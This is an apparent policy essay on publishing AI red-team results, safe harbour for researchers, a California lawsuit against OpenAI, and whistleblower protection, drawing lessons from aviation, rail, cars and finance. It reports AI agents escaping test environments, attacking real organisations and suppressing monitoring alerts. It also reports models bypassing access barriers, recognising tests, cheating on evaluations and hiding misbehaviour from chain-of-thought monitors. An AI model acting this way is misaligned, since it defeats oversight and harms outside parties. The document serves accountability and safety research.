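In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found some OpenAI models more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when uncertain. The exercise showed that competitors could examine each other's models and publish unflattering results, though its findings are weak evidence about current models, which have replaced all those tested.

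By 2026, outside testers without a competing model were doing more of this work. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest ones. When an outside tester publishes its own results, readers can compare them with the developer's account, although Irregular still needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the model.

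### Protecting people who report flaws

Many people who could find flaws in a model have no agreement with its developer. A university researcher who tries to make a commercial model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service. The company could close her account, and she might fear a lawsuit even if she reports everything she finds. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not protect outsiders who test a model.

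*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers file standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. In return, developers would offer a legal *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow those rules. A shared centre would send each report to all the developers it might affect, since a weakness in one model often exists in others.

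The proposal adapts *coordinated disclosure*, a common practice in software security. Suppose a researcher finds a gap in a model's filter and tells the developer on 1 March. They agree on 90 days for repairs, and on 30 May she publishes her findings, whether or not the repairs are finished. This gives the company time to act but doesn't let it prevent her from publishing.

Model flaws do not fit this procedure perfectly. A software company can often repair a specific line of code, but a model that refuses one version of a harmful request may accept another, so it is harder to tell when the flaw has been fixed. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting disclosure to AI safeguards.

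A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so safe harbour should depend on conduct, such as reporting promptly, leaving other people's data alone and withholding dangerous details until the deadline. If a statute provided this protection, researchers would not have to rely on each company's goodwill. The statute would also need to cover account suspensions, because a researcher who has lost access cannot check whether a fix works.

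### Objections to published results

**Published results are hard to compare.** OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards, because its tests, policies and scoring methods change. It also built some of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so those models score poorly on them. A new model may look better partly because the tests were not built from its own failures.

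A regulator could follow Euro NCAP and require a small set of common tests, run by the same outside testers on every developer's model. AISI already ran common tests on three OpenAI models for its report on Astra. Developers could still publish their own tests, which may suit their products better and adapt faster to new dangers.

Companies train for the test, much as some car makers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS hit in its crash tests. OpenAI took steps against this. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker program it had not used in training, and it built some other tests only after Astra's training was complete. In one of these later tests, models doing office work ran into a barrier such as an access warning. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results are better evidence than scores on a test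 the company had trained against, but OpenAI still designed the test, ran it and chose to publish the results. An outside evaluator could keep some tests secret and publish them only after it stops using them.

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's software did. Apollo found that Astra mentioned that it might be undergoing a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

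One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's coding sessions and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued them. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The gap was about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested.

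But the monitor that raised these flags relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. The monitor might therefore have missed some misbehaviour, making the improvement look larger than it was. Readers can spot this possible reporting bias only because OpenAI published both findings.

Models can also cheat on tests of their abilities. Every model that AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report this when asked. A published score should therefore come with an explanation of how the testers checked that the model had really done the task.

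A duty to publish could discourage testing, because the easiest way for a company to get a clean report is to test less thoroughly. SB 53 makes this easier by letting each developer choose its own assessments. Requiring a minimum amount of testing would help, such as 200 hours by specialists for each major risk. A rule that treats hiding or failing to fix a flaw as a violation, but not the discovery itself, would also help.

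Published red-team results can help attackers, so developers have good reason to withhold attack instructions, but usually not success rates. Knowing that specialists got past a filter in 3 of 1,200 attempts could help a hospital decide whether to use the model, and would be of little use to a criminal. One exception is a high success rate for an unrepaired weakness, which would help attackers choose a target. Developers should wait to publish it until they have repaired the weakness.

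Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents, with open internet access and some safety filters off, took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that requires testing models with their safeguards off should also require evaluators to isolate the tests and report their own incidents.

### Who sees what, and when

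*Staged disclosure* resolves much of the conflict between openness and security by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The regulator receives everything before the model is released, including the attacks, the records of each attempt and the failed repairs. Other developers receive a private warning if the flaw could affect their models. The public receives a summary on the day of release, and more detail once the developer has repaired the flaw or a fixed deadline has passed.

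The summary does not have to be long. For an invented model, it might read as follows:

> Six outside specialists attacked the release version of the model for 240 hours, with all safeguards on. They made 1,200 attempts to get detailed help with a cyberattack and succeeded 3 times. After the company changed its filter, the specialists repeated the 3 successful attempts 100 times each, and none worked. The regulator has the full results.

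This covers the whole list without giving an attacker anything to copy. A reader can also see the limits of the retest, which covered only the 3 known attacks. Each attack failed 100 times but could still have a success rate of about 3%.

SB 53 has parts of such a system. The state receives confidential reports on incidents and on the risks from internal use, and the public receives a summary of the tests, but the state does not automatically receive the full results. Developers must already keep whatever they redact for five years, so a drafter could require them to send the regulator the complete version when they publish the redacted one.

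The system also depends on a regulator that can understand what it receives. An office with two technical staff could not properly check 10,000 pages of test records a month, even if developers disclosed everything. The regulator could rely on auditors to read the full results, or check a random sample itself. It would also need good security, since a collection of working attacks on every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves.

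### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit treats a company's public statements about safety as claims that a court can test and punish. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that the company trained and tested models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and attack other organisations.

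California's attorney general alleges in a complaint that OpenAI assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping before the Hugging Face attack (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The state claims that misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also claims that unsafe testing created a *public nuisance*, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.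 At that rate, a defendant would need 400 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation.

The Unfair Competition Law covers more kinds of statements than SB 53, which bans misleading claims only about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its own framework. A promise that test environments are secure might fall outside SB 53 but still mislead customers.

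OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with the attorney general's office.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI, including the figure of more than 80 incidents, came from its own disclosures. Bonta cited the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to publish less, which would be harder to do if a law specified what they must publish. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also offers some protection, though only under that act, to a company that reports honestly and turns out to be wrong.

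No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone, broke the law or created a public nuisance.

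## What protected reporting has done in aviation, car making and finance

People who report their own mistakes need a different kind of protection from people who accuse their employer. A pilot who misheard an altitude needs to know that she won't lose her licence for admitting it. A mechanic who says his manager told him to sign off a repair that nobody had done needs to keep his job after the manager finds out who complained. Aviation has long experience with confidential error reporting, which protects people who admit mistakes, while most measurements of whistleblowing's effects come from finance.

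### A near miss that nobody passed on

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles airport near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2021). United told its own pilots about it, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

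The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme received no reports in six months. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, and a recent FAA scheme had given them reason to distrust it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes that earlier scheme, which collected reports of near collisions from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew the scheme's immunity after about a year, and so few people then sent reports that it abandoned the scheme.

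The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the FAA itself could not receive the reports. The FAA therefore turned to NASA, which already employed researchers who studied human error and had no power to punish pilots. Under their agreement of August 1975, the FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity, while NASA sets policy and runs the system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

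### How the immunity works

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and levels off 700 feet too low. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports it:

1. She sends NASA a written report within ten days of the mistake, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name still attached.
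3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip of the form that bears her name and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything in the report that could identify her or others.
4. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can investigate and formally find that she broke a rule, but it cannot use her report against her.
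5. She produces the stamped strip, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension. The mistake must have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of these reports.

The immunity was once much broader. If anybody reported an incident in time, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved in it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not take another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

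Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them within the 45-day limit. Pilots and controllers warned that people would stop reporting. The two sides compromised by keeping confidentiality but limiting immunity to people who filed reports themselves and had no earlier violation under the programme.

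Reporting to ASRS still grew, from about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to generally more than 10,000 a month now, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Part of the growth probably comes from easier online forms and from airlines forwarding copies of their internal reports. Even so, the contrast with the near-collision scheme suggests that people need some protection before they will report, but that a regulator does not have to forgive everyone involved.

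FAA immunity protects pilots from the regulator, but the FAA's rules do not stop an airline from disciplining them. This limits its use as a model for AI, because AI engineers have no government licence to lose and any pressure to stay silent would more likely come from their employer.

### What the reports changed

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts about particular hazards. In one early case, a pilot approached Las Vegas on a moonless night after a controller had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had reported the same problem, so NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

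NASA also credits the system with contributing to larger changes:

- *crew resource management*, which trains crews to communicate and to question one another's decisions
- the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps pilots from unnecessary tasks and conversation at critical stages of a flight
- equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision
- the change of title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", which makes clear that the second pilot has a job to do

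Accidents and other research also pushed the industry towards these changes. Bond claimed in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that ASRS identified. An official evaluation that year was much more favourable, though it reported that the system had not yet significantly changed how aviation was organised.

No study appears to isolate the effect of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on accidents. The system opened to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The number of reports can't be used to measure the effect either, because it depends on people's willingness to report as well as on how often incidents happen.

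### The airlines' own programmes

An anonymous national database can show that pilots often misread a chart, but it cannot identify which pilots need more training. Airlines can identify and retrain them through Aviation Safety Action Programs, which Aero Crew News' *Searching for Safety in the Airline Industry Part Two* calls the most widely recognised voluntary reporting programmes at airlines. The company, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and a committee with a member from each reviews the reports and tries to agree on a response, such as retraining the pilot or rewriting a procedure. If the committee accepts a report, the pilot normally avoids punishment.

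These committees can fix a problem more directly than ASRS can, but staff have to trust their own employer with the report. The union's seat on the committee helps build that trust.

Smaller operators can join a shared programme. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a charter aviation foundation, counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the regulatory violations in them fell from six to none. The foundation suggests that flying may have become safer or that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, but admits that people may just have reported less.

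### A better test on the railways

American railways copied ASRS and, unlike aviation, were able to evaluate the result. NASA receives the reports and removes names. At each railway, a team of managers, union members and federal inspectors looks for causes and recommends fixes. The arrangement also protects workers from discipline by their employer for agreed kinds of mistakes, which the FAA's immunity does not.

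*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four railroad pilot sites for five years each. Derailments fell by between 20% and 41% at three of them, although at least one of these reductions was not statistically significant. According to staff surveys, safety culture improved at all four sites. Injuries fell at one. The Federal Railroad Administration set up the programme and sponsored the evaluation, and one of its employees was a co-author.

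Protected reporting could plausibly prevent accidents by getting hazards fixed sooner. A train that runs through a wrongly set switch damages it, and the damaged switch can derail the next train. Workers at one site said that protection from discipline made them more willing to tell managers about damaged switches, which the railway could then repair immediately.

*Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. The comparison also could not separate the programme's effect from that of other safety measures.

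How railways responded to reports may explain part of this. Of 232 actions they took, 43.5% were administrative, such as a written notice or a new procedure, 27.2% were symbolic, such as a sign, and only 15.5% were engineering changes. Most railways did not formally track whether their actions worked. A company may receive thousands of reports without becoming much safer if it responds to each one only with a memo.

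Companies may also leave a voluntary scheme that seems to work. Derailments fell at three of the four pilot sites, including at least one of the two that belonged to freight railways, yet by 2019 no dedicated freight railway was taking part. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a new trial at one of the country's largest railways.

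### Why warnings went nowhere at General Motors

TWA never learned of United's near miss because the two airlines had no way to share such information. General Motors had plenty of warnings about a dangerous ignition switch, but its departments passed them from one to another for about a decade.

General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the power steering failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. General Motors began to recall the cars only in February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

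General Motors hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) describes a chain of small failures. The engineer responsible for the switch approved it even though it did not meet the company's specification. Staff learned early that cars were stalling but treated this as a customer convenience issue, because they did not realise that the fault also disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper linked the switch to the airbag failure in 2007, but his report sat unused in the company's files. The engineer had meanwhile approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so later investigators could not understand why only the older cars had the problem.

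Valukas found that committees discussed the switch repeatedly without anyone taking responsibility for it. Employees described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it, and the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed each hand at somebody else. Some did not take notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers disapproved.

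Fear of retaliation also played a part. Courtland Kelley, a quality inspector, had sued General Motors in 2003, claiming that it had punished him for raising safety problems with other cars, but he lost the case. Steven Oakley, who took over from him on the Cobalt, told Valukas's investigators that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he thought Kelley had lost the job for doing so. Retaliation, or even a widespread belief that it happened, can therefore silence people who were not involved in the original dispute.

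Valukas found no deliberate cover-up, but General Motors had commissioned his report, and his law firm had worked for the company before. In 2015 the company admitted to prosecutors that from about the spring of 2012 it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator, and it paid $900 million.

General Motors already had engineers, lawyers and investigators looking at the switch, so a confidential channel would have helped Oakley only if someone outside the committees had read his report and been able to demand an answer.

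### The reward for a Hyundai engineer

Congress passed the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act in 2015. It lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reward people who work for car makers, parts suppliers or dealers and report serious defects or violations. If the information is original and leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the agency can pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. A separate 2012 law prohibits retaliation.

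Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, had told the agency in 2016 that the company was mishandling defects in engines that could seize or catch fire. Hyundai fired him that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled the American agency's claims that they had recalled cars too late and given it inaccurate information. They agreed to pay $81 million in cash, among other terms, and in 2021 the agency awarded Kim the maximum share:

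$81 million × 0.30 = $24.3 million

This was the first award under the law. The case shows that an insider, even one in another country, can give a regulator evidence it would struggle to find itself. But Kim lost his job within months and waited five years for the money. He would have received none if the agency had settled for a recall without a penalty. Someone who reports a danger early enough for the company to repair it cheaply may therefore receive no award.

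### Measured effects on fraud and safety complaints

Studies of whistleblowing in finance have larger samples and better comparisons than these individual cases. They have measured four different things.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined more than a million reports that staff at American listed companies made through internal hotlines. Companies with one standard deviation more reports had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. If report numbers mainly reflected misconduct, these companies should have had more lawsuits, so the result suggests that staff at companies with few reports are more likely to be keeping quiet. However, well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

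In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US labour department's workplace safety agency. Compared with similar companies, they became less likely to misreport their finances, and the change lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint. Some of the change may be regression to the mean, since people tend to complain when a company's conduct is at its worst.

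**Rewards.** Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has paid whistleblowers on terms much like those of the later car-safety law. Some companies were already exposed to whistleblower rewards, because state pension funds owned their shares and those states rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared these companies with others that were newly exposed, and estimated that the federal programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22%. Because fraud is hidden, every such estimate depends on how the researchers detect it. But rewards should bring more fraud to light, which would make a real decline look smaller.

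Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied what happened when American states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce how much a worker loses if fired for complaining. Workers made more safety complaints to OSHA after the increases. This suggests that some had known about hazards before but could not afford to report them, and that financial support can encourage reporting even without a reward.

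The results on fraud may not fully apply to accidents. Fraud is usually deliberate, so the people committing it can weigh the risk that a colleague will report them, and it leaves records that an insider can copy. Both points also apply to a manager at an AI company who hides a bad test result from an auditor.

Many accidents begin with a hazard that nobody has recognised. The crew of Flight 514 had nothing to blow the whistle on, because they did not know they had misunderstood their clearance. Staff who don't realise that a test environment has a gap cannot report it either, whatever the reward, but they can report the unusual event that first reveals it. Error reporting is better suited to this kind of danger than whistleblowing. The General Motors case falls in between, because staff knew the facts for years but did not put them together.

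The study of unemployment benefits comes closest to measuring physical safety, but it counted complaints rather than injuries. Complaints can lead to inspections, and random workplace inspections in California and elsewhere reduced injuries, which suggests a link between complaints and injuries. Nobody seems to have measured whether stronger protection leads to fewer accidents.

### How often retaliation claims succeed

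American workers who suffer retaliation usually have to complain to OSHA first, and few of them win. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of a 2002 law that protects whistleblowers at listed companies. Employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that went on to a Labor Department judge.

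OSHA now enforces more than 20 whistleblower laws. In recent years it has upheld only one or two complaints in every hundred. Roughly a fifth end in a settlement, which may give the worker something, and workers withdraw many others. OSHA dismisses most of the rest.

Some of these claims are certainly weak, but the figures do not establish employers' conclusion that most are. Moberly found that OSHA often rejected claims on legal technicalities, such as a missed deadline or an employer that the law did not cover, without deciding whether the company had punished the worker for reporting. A subsidiary's employees, for instance, might find that the law protected only the parent company's employees. An employer can also usually give another reason for a dismissal, and keeps most of the documents that could disprove it.

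The low success rate weakens deterrence. Suppose a manager expects that a fired engineer has a 60% chance of filing a claim and that 25% of claims end in a payment, which averages $200,000. The expected cost of firing her is

0.60 × 0.25 × $200,000 = $30,000

These figures are invented, but a manager who wants to protect a release worth millions would hardly notice such a cost. Potential whistleblowers may therefore reasonably expect to lose their jobs even if retaliation is illegal, which is why a reward matters to them.

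### Whether rewards encourage weak claims or bypass the company

A large reward might tempt people to send in poor tips, and the SEC's experience partly supports this worry. It received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI regulator with a small staff could not investigate that many, so it would need a quick way to set aside repetitive or empty reports.

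Better evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that courts dismissed more of the health-care cases, as they should have if rewards mainly attracted false accusations. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

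A bad tip also has a downside for its sender and rarely earns a reward, because both American reward programmes pay whistleblowers only if the regulator collects a penalty. The regulator does most of the work of checking weak tips, and the company suffers mainly if an investigation begins or the accusation becomes public.

The other common objection is that employees will go straight to the government to claim the money, and the company will lose its chance to fix the problem quickly. According to the SEC, about four in five of the insiders who received awards had first raised their concerns inside the company. This is reassuring, but it covers only people who received awards. The SEC can pay more to those who used internal channels, and nobody knows whether the thousands who received no award also reported internally first.

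The law can encourage people to bypass the company. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the 2010 law's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager must rely on the older and weaker law that Moberly studied. A careful lawyer might therefore advise her to contact the SEC before raising the problem at work.

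Congress took the opposite approach in the car-safety law. If a car maker has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, an employee must normally use it to qualify for an award. She can go directly to the regulator if she reasonably expects retaliation or reasonably believes that the company already knows about the problem. Oakley could probably have used either exception at General Motors.

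## Writing whistleblower protection for AI workers

An AI engineer who warns the government about a dangerous model may have no legal protection if her company has broken no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The laws that cover private companies mostly address specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York also protects reports of serious dangers to public health and safety.

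Many dangerous AI practices are legal until somebody gets hurt. Suppose an engineer had noticed in June 2026 that agents could escape from OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI had fired her for telling a federal agency. She might have had no legal claim, because a badly isolated test is not in itself a crime.

### The 2024 agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The company wanted him to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise never to criticise it. He refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

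In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. In the passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), they argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share this with governments. They said this makes employees some of the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they argued, because the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

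The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to welcome open criticism. It also asked them not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter gave few details about what the companies had done wrong. This lack of detail made the letter weak evidence of any particular danger. But the letter mainly complained about the agreements that stopped people from giving details, and OpenAI had already backed down over Kokotajlo's equity, which showed that this complaint had some basis.

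### The laws and the pending bill

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, added employee protections to the state's labour code. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate that May. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the 2025 bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

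Congress could also weaken California's law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a bipartisan House package would move frontier safety rules from the states to the federal government. If the package ended SB 53's disclosure duties, California workers would have fewer violations to report, even if the state's ban on retaliation survived.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. Each member country applies the directive through its own legislation, so some details vary.

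### Who the law covers

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk only if they come from a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this could mean only specialists in catastrophic risk or also include everyone who works on information security. A court may have to decide. An earlier version of the bill protected any employee, and lawmakers also removed protection for contractors, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded.

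One argument for the narrow version is that specialists can best judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. But other staff may see trouble first. For example, an engineer who runs the computer network could notice that supposedly isolated agents are messaging each other. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed the company had broken a law, including SB 53's own disclosure rules, but not if she reported a danger that was still legal. Few engineers could work out in advance which case applied to them, and someone unsure of her protection may say nothing.

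Leaving out contractors is harder to justify, because AI companies often use them for red teaming and safety evaluations. The federal bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. But it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would not protect METR's staff against a developer that pays METR nothing. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes covering everyone with access to a system under a written agreement. To protect evaluators, the law would also need to define retaliation more broadly, since a developer cannot fire them but can cut off their access.

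The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work because of a whistleblower's report. Without protection for relatives, a company could retaliate against an engineer by penalizing her husband at work. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this protection matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

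### Which concerns count

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. The risk must meet the law's usual threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

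The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently would not count, and neither would an attack in which a criminal directs the model, however many people it harms. The threshold is also hard for a worker to apply. An engineer who thinks a fault has a small chance of killing between 10 and 500 people cannot know whether a court would call that risk catastrophic.

A high threshold makes more sense for SB 53's publication duties, where it limits the work the law creates for companies. Protecting an employee who mentions a smaller danger places very little burden on a company.

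The federal bill has no such threshold. It protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It also protects reports of violations of federal law and of security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The worker needs only a reasonable belief. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" test for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

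This definition would probably cover the engineer who noticed the gap in the test environment. But it protects reports of a company's *failure to respond* to a danger, so an engineer who warns a regulator on the day she finds the problem may have trouble showing that the company has failed to do anything. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The EU directive protects reports of legal breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, and a worker may be protected for reporting it, before any harm occurs.

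The EU code of practice also supports whistleblowers. One of its examples of a "healthy risk culture" is a company not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to think the information is true. Another is anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns. But the code is voluntary and these are only examples, so a worker who lost her job could not easily use them to sue.

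### Where a report may go

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It omits the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports and confidential risk summaries. An engineer who thinks one of those summaries plays down a danger might contact the office that received it, but her report would be unprotected if no law had been broken.

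The federal bill protects workers who report to any regulatory or law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. It also protects reports inside the company to managers and anyone else the worker reasonably believes can address the problem. Under both the bill and SB 53, an employee can go to her manager or to the government first. Both avoid a gap in the 2010 financial law, which the Supreme Court found did not protect people who had reported only inside the company.

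A protected report is of little use if the recipient cannot act on it. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law, and that the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Europe's AI Office has stronger powers over developers, and people can use its online tool to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive also requires national authorities to tell the whistleblower what they have done, normally within three months. American lawmakers could add a similar deadline.

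### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for reporting a danger. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the discrimination, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

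SB 53 and the federal bill divide the burden of proof in nearly the same way. The worker has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. The federal bill borrows this test from the law that protects aviation workers.

Suppose an engineer reports a danger on 1 March and her company fires her on 20 March, officially for copying confidential files to a personal laptop. The timing suggests that the report played a part. The company would have a strong defence if it had fired all five of the other people who copied files in the previous two years. If it had only warned those five, its explanation would look like an excuse.

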